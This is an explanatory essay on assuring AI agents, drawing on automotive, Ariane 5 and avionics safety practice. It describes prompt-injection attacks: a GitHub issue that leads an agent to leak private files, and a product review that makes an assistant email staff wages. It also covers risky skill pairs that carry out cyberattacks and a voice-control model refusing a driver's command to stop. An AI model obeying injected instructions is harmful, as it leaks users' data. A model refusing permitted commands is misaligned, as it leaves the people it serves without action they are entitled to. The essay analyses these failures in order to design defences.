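*Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested real skills from two public stores. From 4,000 skills, the researchers chose 560 pairs whose functions could together carry out one of eight kinds of cyberattack, and ran them unmodified in an isolated environment. When the user's prompt described only a harmless task, 17.0 percent of attempts ended in the harmful result. When the prompt helped the agent connect the two skills, the rate was 27.9 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Three security scanners, which examine one skill at a time, had passed about 98 percent of the skills.

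The 17.0 percent rate applies to pairs selected to cause harm. For random pairs from the same stores, the rate was 3.1 percent. An ordinary user's risk could be lower or higher than 3.1 percent, because people choose skills that work well together, and skills that combine well for a task may also combine well for an attack.

To estimate how many risky pairs a store contains, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, examined 1,520 skills from ClawHub, the store for the OpenClaw agent. Their program, SkillReact, searches each skill's text and code for signs of eight abilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network. It then compares the combined abilities with ten forbidden patterns. It flags a pair of skills, s₁ and s₂, if

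P ⊆ A(s₁) ∪ A(s₂)

where A(s) is the set of abilities of skill s and P is a forbidden pattern. If one skill can read files and the other can send data, for example, the pair matches the pattern for leaking data.

Of the 1,520 skills, 651 matched no pattern alone. They form 211,575 pairs, and the program flagged 47,075 of those, or 22 percent. One person, helped by two language models, then reviewed a sample of 200 matches. The share upheld was roughly one in five, after the researchers weighted the patterns by how common they were. Many of the rest were false alarms in which the program had treated a phrase such as "no API keys needed" as a sign of access to passwords. The researchers estimate that about 4 percent of the pairs are risky. This figure is rough because it depends on assumptions about pairs that match several patterns, and because the only reviewer saw the language models' verdicts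 before deciding.

Wang and colleagues also sent six models the same harmful request with different skills installed. The models agreed to it in 17 of 18 trials with no skills and in 11 of 18 with a risky pair of skills. They had no working tools and only had to say whether they would comply, so the result may not contradict the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. It suggests that the pair didn't make the models more willing to comply. The second skill would probably matter by making an agent more able to carry out the request, which this test couldn't measure.

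### How a private file becomes public

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which injected instructions led an agent to leak private files through GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. The attacker could plant the instructions in an issue, a kind of bug report that anyone can file on a public project. The agent read the issue, fetched files from a private repository and published their contents in a proposed change to the public code. Each step was an ordinary use of the GitHub connector, which the agent's owner had installed to do all three.

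The programmer and blogger Simon Willison has proposed a simple test for this danger. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An integrator can treat these as three flags:

unsafe = reads private data AND reads untrusted content AND can send data out

The GitHub connector has all three flags by itself, and so does the shop's email connector, since strangers can write to the inbox and the assistant can send replies. The flags can also come from different connectors. Suppose the shop adds three connectors to a second assistant, used by its staff, which until then read only what employees typed.

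| Connector | Private data | Untrusted content | Sends data out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll files | Yes | No | No | Pass |
| Product reviews | No | Yes | No | Pass |
| Outgoing email | No | No | Yes | Pass |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fail |

The connectors pass when tested alone or in pairs. With all three, a stranger could post a review that tells the assistant to look up everyone's wages and email them to him. The flags reveal this risk without any test of combinations, and someone has to label each tool only once, however many combinations are possible.

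But the labels have to be right, and the right ones aren't always obvious. If the first connector read customers' orders instead of payroll files, it would probably need the second flag too, because customers can type what they like into a delivery note. Orders and email together would then fail even without the reviews. Willison points out that a tool can pass on stolen information by loading an image or offering the user a link to click, so a connector that can open any web address needs the third flag even if its supplier describes it as read-only. The shop's website assistant starts with the second flag because anyone can write to it.

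The check also covers only data theft by an outsider. It misses cases where an agent leaks private data by mistake, without reading anything untrusted. It also misses cases where an agent follows a stranger's instruction to pay a refund, which can send out money without sending any data.

### Deciding where data may flow

Doshi and colleagues propose rules that cover accidents as well as attacks. Their main example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user books an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague, giving the appointment as the reason. No attacker is involved, and each of the three tools works correctly.

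The remedy begins with a hazard analysis using System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method engineers apply to aircraft and self-driving cars. The developers list the people the agent affects and what each of them values, then ask how they could lose it. For example, the user could lose privacy if an email includes personal details, and the other people at the meeting could lose prompt notice if the agent changes the time without telling anyone. The developers then decide which losses matter enough to prevent and write a requirement for each.

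A program can't enforce "respect the user's privacy", so the developers next turn the requirements into precise rules about data and the order of tool calls. In the example, an email must not contain information that is private to anyone other than its recipient, and when the agent changes a meeting, it must immediately email everyone attending.

To apply the first rule, the software has to know which data is private. Doshi and colleagues want every MCP connector to declare what its tools can do, whether its data is confidential and whether that data comes from a trusted source. The labels then follow the data. If the agent summarises a private event, the summary must be at least as private as the event:

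privacy(summary) ≥ privacy(event)

A separate program checks each tool call against the labels before the call takes effect. Because the model doesn't run the check, a prompt injection can't talk it out of applying a rule. There are four kinds of rule:

| Kind | What it does | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Stops a flow | Private details may not go into an email |
| Require | Demands a step | An email to each attendee must follow a change |
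| Allow | Lets a flow pass without asking | The first notice of a change needs no approval |
| Confirm | Asks the user | The user decides whether an email may include a private detail |

A single blocking rule would stop the GitHub leak. The connector would label the file as private and the publishing tool as one that writes to the outside world. When the agent tried to pass the file's contents to the publishing tool, the program would block the call, whatever the bug report had told the agent to do.

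Finally, the developers check the rules. Doshi and colleagues described the calendar agent in Alloy, a language for formal models, and used Alloy's software to try every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The software quickly found a sequence that leaked private data when the agent had no rules. After they added the rules, it found none, and the agent could still move a meeting and tell the attendees.

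Doshi and colleagues proved this for a small model of an agent. They have not tested it in a working product, and they still have to build the program that would intercept real tool calls. The proof also assumes correct labels, but MCP currently makes such labels optional and advises applications not to trust them. If a supplier marked private files as public, the rule would not protect those files even if it were followed.

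### What fixed rules cost

The strictest rule that Doshi and colleagues suggest for the calendar would forbid any email after the agent has listed the user's events. This would prevent the leak, but the agent could no longer do its job, because it has to list events to notice a clash and send an email whenever it moves a meeting. A less drastic option is to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email. Another is to allow only approved email templates, but then the agent could no longer negotiate a new time, which is one of the reasons for using an agent instead of an ordinary program.

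Labels that follow the data can have a similar effect. The text a model writes may depend on anything in its prompt, so a cautious system has to treat everything the model writes after reading a private file as private. A coding agent that had opened such a file could not publish anything for the rest of the session, even code unrelated to the file. Some researchers try to track which data actually influenced an output, but the guarantee then depends on the tracking being accurate.

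False alarms are another problem. If the shop picked ten skills at random from the 651 that individually passed SkillReact's test, they would form 45 pairs. At the rates that Wang and colleagues estimated, the program would flag about ten of those pairs, and about two would be risky. An employee of the shop could check ten warnings, but a store with thousands of skills could not do this for every customer. A store that refused every skill that matches a forbidden pattern by itself would lose 869 of the 1,520 skills, or more than half.

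Asking the user to approve an action instead of blocking it keeps the agent more useful, but people may approve almost anything after enough prompts, as most of Anthropic's testers did. Doshi and colleagues want to ask only when an action could cause a real loss. They accept that their guarantees will make agents less useful and plan to measure by how much.

A model that reviews each call is more flexible than a fixed rule, and in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues it cost less than eight points of success. But Willison considers a filter that stops 95 percent of attacks a failure by the standards of web security, because attackers can try again. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 14 attempts succeeds is

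1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51 percent

A fixed rule with correct labels blocks a forbidden data flow however many times it is attempted. It is therefore worth the restriction where a single leak would be serious and the work seldom needs that flow. A model's judgement suits cases where the harm is small or reversible and nobody can write the rule in advance.

The shop can sometimes avoid most of this loss by dividing the work. It could give one staff assistant the payroll files and outgoing email, and another the product reviews and outgoing email. Each would have only two of the three flags. The first could still send out payslips, although it might send one to the wrong person, and the second could still answer reviewers. The shop would lose only the tasks that need both sources, such as working out a bonus for employees whom customers have praised. The two assistants would also need separate memories,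 because otherwise a review that the second saved could reach the first.

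## Car components developed before the car is known

The supplier of a connector describes it without knowing which other tools the shop has installed. Suppliers to the car industry have the same problem. A company that wants to sell microcontrollers to several manufacturers has to design and test each chip before it knows which cars will contain it. The industry has a written procedure for such parts, which also offers a way to think about language models.

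### Assumed requirements and assumptions of use

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, meaning protection against hazards caused by faulty electrical and electronic systems. Engineers normally start from the vehicle. They define a function, such as locking the steering column, and ask what could happen if it malfunctioned. They rate each hazard with an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. They then derive safety goals and use those to set requirements for each piece of hardware and software.

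A supplier that doesn't yet know which vehicle its part will go into can't take the early steps, so the standard lets it assume their results. The standard calls such a part a Safety Element out of Context. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, gives microcontrollers and generic communication software as typical examples. The supplier writes down the safety requirements it expects a vehicle to place on the part, develops and verifies the part against them, and makes a safety case. It also lists its assumptions of use, which are the conditions the rest of the vehicle has to meet. The requirements and assumptions both go into a safety manual.

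The integrator has to compare the assumed requirements with the real ones and check every assumption of use. If something doesn't match, the part is unsuitable unless the integrator adds safety measures. The supplier's ASIL rating is valid only in a vehicle that matches the assumptions. ZVEI warns that buyers easily overlook how much work this takes. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) had already examined the difficulties of dividing the work between a carmaker, its direct supplier and a chip maker.

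### One controller in two machines

*Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, by Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, applies the whole procedure to one component. The component is part of a wheel loader rather than a car because makers of heavy vehicles were then preparing for the standard to cover them too. It moves the loader's arm to a stored position when the driver presses a button.

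The researchers first assumed two hazards. The arm might move unexpectedly, which is dangerous in traffic or near bystanders, and hydraulic oil might escape as a mist and catch fire on a hot surface. They derived six requirements from these hazards. For example, the component must switch off at high speed, stop the arm within 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees) of the stored position, and switch off if the movement takes too long, because slow movement may be a sign of a leak.

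They then wrote two kinds of safety contract. A strong contract, with assumptions A and guarantee G, has to hold in every machine that uses the component. A weak contract, with assumptions B and guarantee H, applies only in some machines:

if A, then G

if A and B, then H

The table shows how the six contracts fared in a very large loader and a small one.

| Contract | Assumption | Guarantee | Large loader | Small loader |
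|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Speed limit set to at most 20 km/h | Switches off above the limit | Met | Met |
| Strong | Inputs have stated ranges | Switches off if an input is out of range or the driver moves the lever | Met | Met |
| Strong | Timer set to 1–1.2 times the arm's full lifting time | Switches off when the timer runs out | Met | Met |
| Weak | Angle sensor and stored position never give a wrong value | Never sends a wrong value | Not met | Not met |
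| Weak | No false button signals or lost lever signals | Never starts by itself | Met | Met |
| Weak | Sensor accurate to 0.02 radians, lifting mechanism to 0.01, stored position exact | Arm stops within 0.04 radians | Not met | Met |

The figures in the last row add up if the component's own error is 0.01 radians, as the contract requires:

0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.04

On a three-metre arm, this is an error of 12 centimetres at the tip. The large loader works slowly on closed sites where nobody needs such precision, so its engineers could treat accuracy as a matter of quality and ignore the unmet contracts. The small loader often works in public places, so its engineers changed the vehicle to suit the component by fitting a better sensor and adding a code that detects errors in the stored position.

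The timer shows how reuse can go wrong without any change to the code. The large loader needs about 10 seconds to raise a full load, and the small one needs about half that. The permitted settings are therefore 10 to 12 seconds for the large loader and 5 to 6 for the small one. An engineer who copied an 11-second setting to the small loader would break a strong contract, and a leak could continue at least five seconds longer before the component reacted.

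When an assumption fails, the integrator does a change-impact analysis. A wrapper, which is software that converts signals into a form the component accepts, may be enough. Otherwise the integrator has to modify or replace the component, or redesign the machine. The check may also reveal that a contract is incomplete, for instance because a timing guarantee depends on compiler settings that nobody listed. Adding the missing assumption means reassessing the component's other timing contracts. If the design of the component or the system changes, Šljivo and colleagues want all its contracts reassessed.

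Their example shows that engineers can follow the method, but not that it prevents accidents. Both machines come from the same product line, which makes reuse easier, but people still have to match the assumed requirements to the real ones. The large loader's safety argument also leaves out the requirement about slow movement, and the researchers don't explain why a leak would matter less there.

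### Ariane 4 software on Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design and software were practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had flown on 57 successful launches, according to the journalist Tim Furniss.

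Part of the software aligned the unit before lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the crew could quickly restart a countdown interrupted in its last seconds. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they were reluctant to change software that worked. The alignment software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. The largest number that fits is

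2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767

Ariane 4 never reached this limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast and exceeded it, and the unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred.

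In the terms of a safety contract, the unit guaranteed correct data if this value stayed within the limit while the alignment software ran. The engineers had found seven variables at risk of such an error, but protected only four to limit the load on the processor. They believed that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. But the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this.

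The specification didn't state the unit's operating restrictions, so nobody had a list of assumptions to compare with the new rocket. It also left out the new rocket's trajectory, as the project partners had agreed. Even with a list of assumptions, the supplier would have needed that flight data to check them.

A realistic test could have exposed the problem without any list. The project originally planned to simulate the complete flight with the real units, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure. The Board recommended stating all restrictions on the use of equipment, searching the code for implicit assumptions, and including trajectory data in specifications and tests. It also criticised the shutdown, because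 the unit could have kept sending its best estimates.

An AI model used to check another could fail in the same way as Ariane's backup. McDermid and colleagues note that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations.

### Six assumptions of use for a language model

Developers also finish general-purpose models before knowing where people will use them. McDermid and colleagues call the analysis of a Safety Element out of Context "similar in concept to evals", the tests that developers run on a model apart from any application. But neither they nor the studies of AI in vehicles discussed below propose treating a general-purpose model as such an element.

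Suppose the developer of the shop's model guarantees that it will refuse a certain share of harmful requests, provided that six assumptions hold.

| Subject | Assumption of use | Can the shop check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The model can call only the tools on a stated list | Yes, by inspecting the scaffold |
| Inputs | Only the user and the shop write text that reaches the model | Yes, by tracing where each part of the prompt comes from |
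| Human approval | A person examines and approves every action that can't be undone | Partly: the software shows that the step exists, but not that the person pays attention |
| Response time | The application can wait ten seconds and does something safe if no answer arrives | Yes, by measuring delays and testing what happens without an answer |
| Memory | Every session starts with an empty memory | Yes, by inspecting the scaffold |
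| Languages | All text is in a language that the developer tested | Partly: the shop can detect languages but can't choose what customers write |

How the developer words an assumption determines whether the shop can check it. The shop can verify that no outsider's text reaches the model, but not that "no input contains a prompt injection", because attackers disguise their injections. But the stricter assumption rules out the email connector, so a shop that wants the connector would need a weak contract for it. The developer might guarantee a lower refusal rate when the model reads outsiders' mail, on the further assumption that the model has no tool for sending data out.

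If the shop started selling in Poland and the developer had tested the model only in English and German, the shop would have the same options as the loader's engineers. It could add a wrapper that translates messages before the model reads them, test the model in Polish, or buy a different model. It could also change the system by sending Polish customers to an employee. The translator would be a new component with its own assumptions, and the shop would have to check that it didn't turn a harmless request into a harmful one or the reverse.

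Developers publish a lot about their models, but most of it has little to do with where people use them. In January 2025, McDermid and colleagues described the main documents, including system cards, company frameworks for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out rules and default behavior. Documents like these could support the guarantee in a contract. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent does describe some conditions of use, such as a limited terminal, supervised browsing and disabled memory. But OpenAI applied these conditions in its own product, so they weren't a list for other companies to check.

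This lack of context also makes published scores hard to use. McDermid and colleagues note that traditional engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million hours, while attempts to get around a model's refusals can succeed tens of percent of the time. They do not judge whether such a rate is acceptable, because that depends on what the model is used for.

### Talk2Drive and the command to stop

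A study from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover shows how much six assumptions of this kind would help a carmaker. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system for controlling a car by voice. The speech recogniser Whisper transcribes what the driver says, a language model interprets it, and the system runs a command that operates the vehicle.

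For each of four models, the researchers spoke 30 commands into a laptop, ten each for motorway driving, intersections and parking. They switched off the system's memory of earlier runs and used a simple set of keyword rules to compare the models' choices.

| Model | Mean delay | Longest delay | Agreement with keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
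| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (model only) | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 |

At 100 km/h, a car would travel about 51 metres during GPT-3.5's average delay and 2.9 kilometres during Gemini's longest. Transcription alone took 1.2 to 1.6 seconds on average, so if the car could wait only one second, the carmaker would have to reject the whole arrangement, however fast the model was. The carmaker could check the assumption about response time with a stopwatch, without access to the model's weights or training data.

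In the most worrying result, the driver said "Stop here please" and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request. None of the six assumptions would have revealed this problem. Nothing was wrong with the tools, the language or the memory, but the carmaker had no guarantee that the model would pass on a command to stop. Refusing is usually cautious in a chat window, but in a moving car it means the driver's command is not carried out. A developer who doesn't know the application can't say whether a refusal is safe. Similarly, on Ariane, a shutdown that suited a single faulty unit was fatal when both units had the same fault.

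Speech recognition caused other problems. Whisper gave Claude an empty text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude chose a lane change to the left. In GPT-5.2's run, Whisper turned an English sentence about leaving a car park into Welsh, although the model still chose the expected command. The assumption about languages has to cover the transcribed text that reaches the model, because a carmaker that checked only which language its drivers spoke would have missed the change to Welsh.

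The study is too small to show how common these failures are, and Feakins and colleagues claim only that they can happen. The refusal occurred once, with the oldest model, and the other three chose to stop. The researchers spoke the commands again for each model, so the models didn't receive identical text. The agreement scores don't measure correctness. For "Please speed up", the keyword rules and all four models chose a lane change to the left. The researchers conclude that models that reason before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars, but they base this on Gemini 3 Flash Preview and another Gemini model that they stopped testing because it was so slow.

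A carmaker could put fixed rules around the model, as the shop can with its payment software. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes this design for an AI component that estimates how much charge a battery has left. A simple monitor checks the battery's voltage and temperature and can block the estimate before an error leads to dangerous overheating. The monitor can take over all the safety requirements only if it can intervene whenever the AI component fails, whatever the type of failure. Otherwise the AI component must still meet some of them. In Talk2Drive, a monitor could block a lane change when another car is alongside. But when the model refuses a request to stop, there is no command to block, so the monitor would have to recognise the word "stop" itself and operate the brakes.

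### No complete specification

Engineers can write down what a lifting-arm controller should do in every case, but they can't do this for a model that answers questions on any subject. ISO/PAS 8800, a companion to ISO 26262 for AI in road vehicles, partly addresses this problem. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies it to software that recognises stop signs. Engineers can't fully specify this software either, because no written rule covers every way a sign can look.

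The engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable. They use the number of signs a car is likely to pass to work out how reliably it must detect each one. They then consider how many camera images it gets of each sign and how much distance it needs to brake comfortably. In the example, they require the software to detect the sign correctly in 95 percent of images taken within 80 metres. They also define the inputs, including the roads and conditions where the car will drive and the format of the images. If the software fails a requirement, or meets it only for some inputs, its developers must report this to the engineers responsible for the vehicle, who can add other safeguards. The developers therefore don't need a complete specification, as long as they know the task, the permitted error rate and the known weaknesses.

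The developer of a general-purpose model has no single task to derive an error rate from. McDermid and colleagues suggest giving integrators classes of possible deviation instead, similar to those engineers use to analyse chemical plants. An "omission" is when something intended doesn't happen, such as a refusal to stop in Talk2Drive. A "commission" is when something happens that shouldn't, such as a lane change in response to an empty text. With these classes, the carmaker would have known to look for both kinds of deviation, but not how often to expect them. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative.

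### Closed development evidence

Carmakers have usually been able to ask for evidence about a machine-learning component from data collection through to testing. A company that buys access to a commercial language model can't see most of that evidence. ISO/PAS 8800 suggests five ways to make an AI system's behavior match human values and intentions, and Feakins and colleagues consider who could apply them. The carmaker can do its own adversarial and robustness testing, use an ethical framework and write instructions for the model, though they point out that such instructions remain untested as a safeguard in safety-critical uses. Reward modelling, which trains a model on human preferences, is costly and mostly left to the model's developer.

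They expect carmakers to rely more on choosing the right model and monitoring it in use. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) also looks for methods suited to closed models. It builds on the BIG argument, which separates the safety case for the model from the safety case for the system.

Secrecy alone doesn't rule out the method. The buyer of a microcontroller also relies on the supplier's safety case without repeating all the work behind it, but that supplier has committed to stated requirements at a stated ASIL, under conditions the buyer can check. A language model developer could keep its training data secret and still make a similar commitment, for example about how often a named version refuses harmless commands in a published test. The carmaker could then run the test itself.

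### Too many uses to list

McDermid and colleagues doubt that the method is easy even for ordinary parts. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one motor in each wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or one or two to drive only the rear wheels. Analysing all these arrangements was more complicated than analysing one actual car. A language model can be used in far more ways than this motor.

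Safety contracts reduce this difficulty because they list conditions instead of uses. Šljivo and colleagues explain that the assumptions in a component's strong contracts define the environments in which it can work. The shop's assistant and a law firm's could both satisfy the same six assumptions, even if the developer had never heard of either. Aircraft engineers combine many such contracts into one argument.

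But the two assistants could cause different harms, such as paying an unjustified refund or giving a client the wrong deadline for an appeal. The law firm could meet the assumptions without learning that deadlines matter. McDermid and colleagues therefore want developers to pass on what they learn from tests about how a model fails, while engineers who know the application analyse the hazards. The developer might report that the model sometimes confuses dates, and the firm could then use its calendar software to calculate every deadline.

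## Modular aircraft computers and safety arguments built in parts

A safety contract covers one component. An aircraft computer may run programs from several suppliers, each with its own contracts, and somebody has to show that the combination is safe when the aircraft is new and after later changes. Aircraft engineers have tried to make this affordable by building the safety argument in parts, so that a change to one part leaves most of the others unchanged.

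### Many programs on one computer

Aircraft designers used to give most functions their own computers. In integrated modular avionics, one computer runs programs for many functions, often from different companies, and engineers can add or move programs during the aircraft's life. Sharing a computer creates a new danger, because a faulty program could overwrite another's data or take up all the processor's time.

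Partitioning prevents this. The platform (the hardware and its operating system) gives each program its own region of memory and fixed slots of processor time. Programs can exchange data only through channels that engineers defined in advance. If a program for cabin displays gets stuck in an endless loop, it wastes only its own slots, and the navigation program still runs on schedule. A supplier can therefore test a program without having all the others. Partitioning doesn't stop a program from sending wrong data through a permitted channel, so engineers have to deal with that separately.

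The freedom to move programs makes approval harder. If each of eight programs could run on any of five processors, there would be

5⁸ = 390,625

possible arrangements, far too many to justify one by one. Engineers could instead write a safety case for a single arrangement, but they would then need a new one whenever they moved or added a program.

The cost of re-approving systems after changes led the UK's Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of aerospace companies that includes BAE Systems, to look for another method. In *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*, Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues (2007) report that, in the companies' experience, the cost of re-approving all but the most trivial changes depended on the size and complexity of the whole system. For many changes, it approached or exceeded the cost of the first approval. The working group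 wanted the cost to depend on the size of the change instead, which would also reduce the need to submit changes in batches.

### Accepting the parts before the aircraft

The main guidance for these computers is DO-297, known in Europe as ED-124, which an American and a European standards committee wrote together. The computer scientist John Rushby, in *Compositional Certification*, lists it as a mechanism for incremental certification. While the committees were still working on it, Rushby described their aim as guidance for approving platforms and components, including ways to organise data that several parties produce and use. One attraction was that a module's supplier would own the evidence about it.

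Under DO-297, a regulator can accept a hardware module or a program by itself, then the assembled computer system, and finally its installation in a particular aircraft. The guidance treats changing an accepted part and reusing it elsewhere as separate tasks. Each acceptance counts towards the aircraft's approval, so the applicant needn't repeat that work, but acceptance alone doesn't permit anyone to fly.

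The platform supplier provides evidence that the partitions work, and each program's supplier provides evidence that the program does its job within its allotted memory and time. The integrator has to show that the chosen programs work together on the platform. The company applying for the aircraft's approval is responsible to the regulator for the whole.

Regulators insist on that last step because acceptable parts can still interact badly. Rushby knows of no stringent certification regime that endorses a safety argument based only on a system's parts. Assessors look at the whole system and inside every component, and the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers. Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that the hazards are in a system's environment, so the agency considers software only as part of a specific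 function in a specific aeroplane.

### Argument modules and the contracts between them

Tim Kelly of the University of York developed a way to divide a safety argument into parts. His paper *Managing Complex Safety Cases* applies ideas from software architecture to large safety cases. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, explains his method and the changes that the working group made after trying it on an aircraft system.

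The engineers first divide the argument into modules, each about one subject, such as a program or the platform. A good module relies on few others. Each module's author makes some of its claims public, so that other modules can use them, and keeps the rest private. The author also lists what the module needs from other modules and the conditions under which its claims hold. The integrator then joins the modules with contracts that record which public claims meet which needs, and why.

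In the working group's example, the module about the programs needs a claim that the platform prevents undesired communication between them. A contract links this claim to the platform module's public claim about partitioning, but a condition lower down in the platform module limits the partitioning claim to partitions p and q. If the integrator puts a program in partition r, the contract doesn't support the claim that the program is isolated. Whoever writes the contract has to copy such conditions into it, because whoever writes the programs' module may never see them.

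A module can also refer directly to a claim in another module, but then engineers who replace the platform's argument have to edit every module that mentions it. If the modules refer to a contract instead, the engineers can edit the contract and leave the modules unchanged. Keeping most claims private also makes changes easier to trace, but it makes a module harder to reuse, because a new integrator may need one of the private claims.

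Kelly originally wrote contracts as tables. The working group found that these had no place for the reasoning that connects a need to a claim, so it wrote each contract as a small argument. The group didn't solve the problem of comparing the conditions on the claim with those on the need. For example, the platform's claim might hold only in certain operating system modes that the programs' authors know nothing about. Fenn and colleagues require that both sets of conditions can be true at once, and that the claim meets the need under the conditions in which the need arises. They say showing this is complex and needs further work.

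### A trial on a mission computer

The UK Ministry of Defence funded a trial of a modular safety case for the mission computer software of an aircraft it was buying from BAE Systems. The engineers wrote the modular case alongside the conventional one so that a failure of the new method would not delay the project. They listed likely changes over the aircraft's life, such as new requests from aircrew, new regulations and discontinued hardware. They used the more important changes to decide where to divide the argument, because a boundary is most useful if it keeps a likely change inside one module.

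The trial showed that engineers can build a modular case for a real computer of this kind. The working group had not finished its method for handling changes, so the trial did not show that a modular case saves money when someone changes the computer. Fenn and colleagues give no figure for savings. They expect large, complex systems to benefit most, because dividing the argument takes extra analysis at the start, and the savings on a small system may never cover the cost of that analysis.

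If a modular safety case omits a dependency from a module's list, a later change can undermine that module without anyone noticing. The trial's engineers searched for dependencies by hand, using existing design information. They considered this adequate for the confidence their argument required, but thought a system with higher risks would need a more formal method.

### Chains of guarantees

The reasoning that joins the modules is called assume-guarantee reasoning. Its basic rule is

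if module 1 guarantees A,

and module 2 guarantees G whenever A holds,

then modules 1 and 2 together guarantee G.

For example, the platform might guarantee that no other program can alter the navigation program's memory (A). The navigation supplier guarantees a correct position (G) as long as A holds. Together, these guarantees ensure a correct position. If the platform's guarantee depends on a further assumption, such as a working power supply, another module has to guarantee that, and so on until the claims rest directly on evidence.

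The chain of guarantees must not be circular. Suppose the shop's assistant can file refund orders and the shop no longer requires the employee's approval. The assistant's integrator promises that it will file only justified orders, provided that the payment software rejects unjustified ones. The payment supplier promises that its software will pay only justified refunds, provided that the assistant files only justified orders. If neither side checks anything, both assumptions are false, so neither promise is broken, and the shop pays every unjustified refund. At least one side must make a guarantee that doesn't depend on the other's.

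A circular argument can be valid if each claim depends only on claims about earlier times. For example, two programs might each guarantee correct data at one step if the other's data was correct at the step before. If both start with correct data, their data stays correct. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao takes a simpler approach for AI systems by having software store the safety claims in a graph that allows no loops, so a claim can't support itself.

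### Adding up uncertain guarantees

Guarantees about AI components usually hold only with some probability. Suppose A fails with a probability of at most 0.01, and G fails even though A holds with a probability of at most 0.02. One of these two things has to happen for G to fail, so

P(G fails) ≤ 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03

This bound doesn't require the failures to be independent. If they were, the figure would be 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.0298, so assuming independence would barely lower it.

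The bound is weak for long chains. With 20 modules that each have a failure probability of up to 0.01, it allows a total failure probability of 0.20. Even 0.03 may be too much if it applies to each request, because 1,000 refund requests could then produce up to 30 failures on average. For comparison, Bloomfield and Rushby give a typical aviation requirement that engineers should not expect the failure during the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type.

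Adding the modules' chances of failure is right when every module has to work. With a backup, harm occurs only if both modules fail. If their chances of failure are 0.01 and 0.02, the chance of harm is 0.0002 when the failures are independent. Without independence, the best general upper bound is the smaller chance, 0.01. Ariane 5's backup unit ran the same software as the main one, so it added no protection against the error that destroyed the rocket.

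### The refund tool in a modular argument

The shop can divide its assistant's safety argument in the same way. Five of the original premises become modules. A sixth module contains a claim that the original argument left unstated, that the filter recognises customers' data.

Each module should record which parts of the system its evidence covers. If every module instead relied on the premise that the tested configuration is the deployed one, any change would require reassessing all of them. Zhao proposes recording the coverage with a cryptographic fingerprint. This is a short code computed from a component, and it changes if anyone alters the component.

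The table shows what happens when the shop adds the refund tool, which files an order for an employee to confirm and returns nothing to the model.

| Module | Public claim | Relies on | With the refund tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | The model can only write text | Its own evidence | Reopens: the claim is false |
| Inputs | The model reads only the customer's message and the help file | Its own evidence | Stands: the tool returns nothing |
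| Refusals | The model declines harmful requests | Actions, Inputs | Reopens: the tests covered only text |
| Approval | An employee approves every refund | Actions | Reopens: the software must hold each order |
| Exits | Everything that leaves passes through the filter | Actions | Reopens: the order has a reference line |
| Filter | The filter recognises customers' data | Its own evidence | Stands: the filter is the same |

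The change-impact analysis starts with the changed parts, which are the scaffold's list of tools and the payment software's new queue of orders. These changes make the claim in the Actions module false. The shop replaces it with a weaker claim, that the model can write text and file refund orders but do nothing else, and supports it by inspecting the scaffold.

The shop then looks up each contract that used the old claim and asks whether the weaker claim is enough. It isn't enough for Refusals, so the shop repeats those tests with the tool installed. For Approval, the shop checks that the payment software pays nothing until an employee confirms the order. For Exits, the shop can remove the problem by having the payment software write the reference line itself, using only the order number. The shop then amends the claim to cover everything the model writes.

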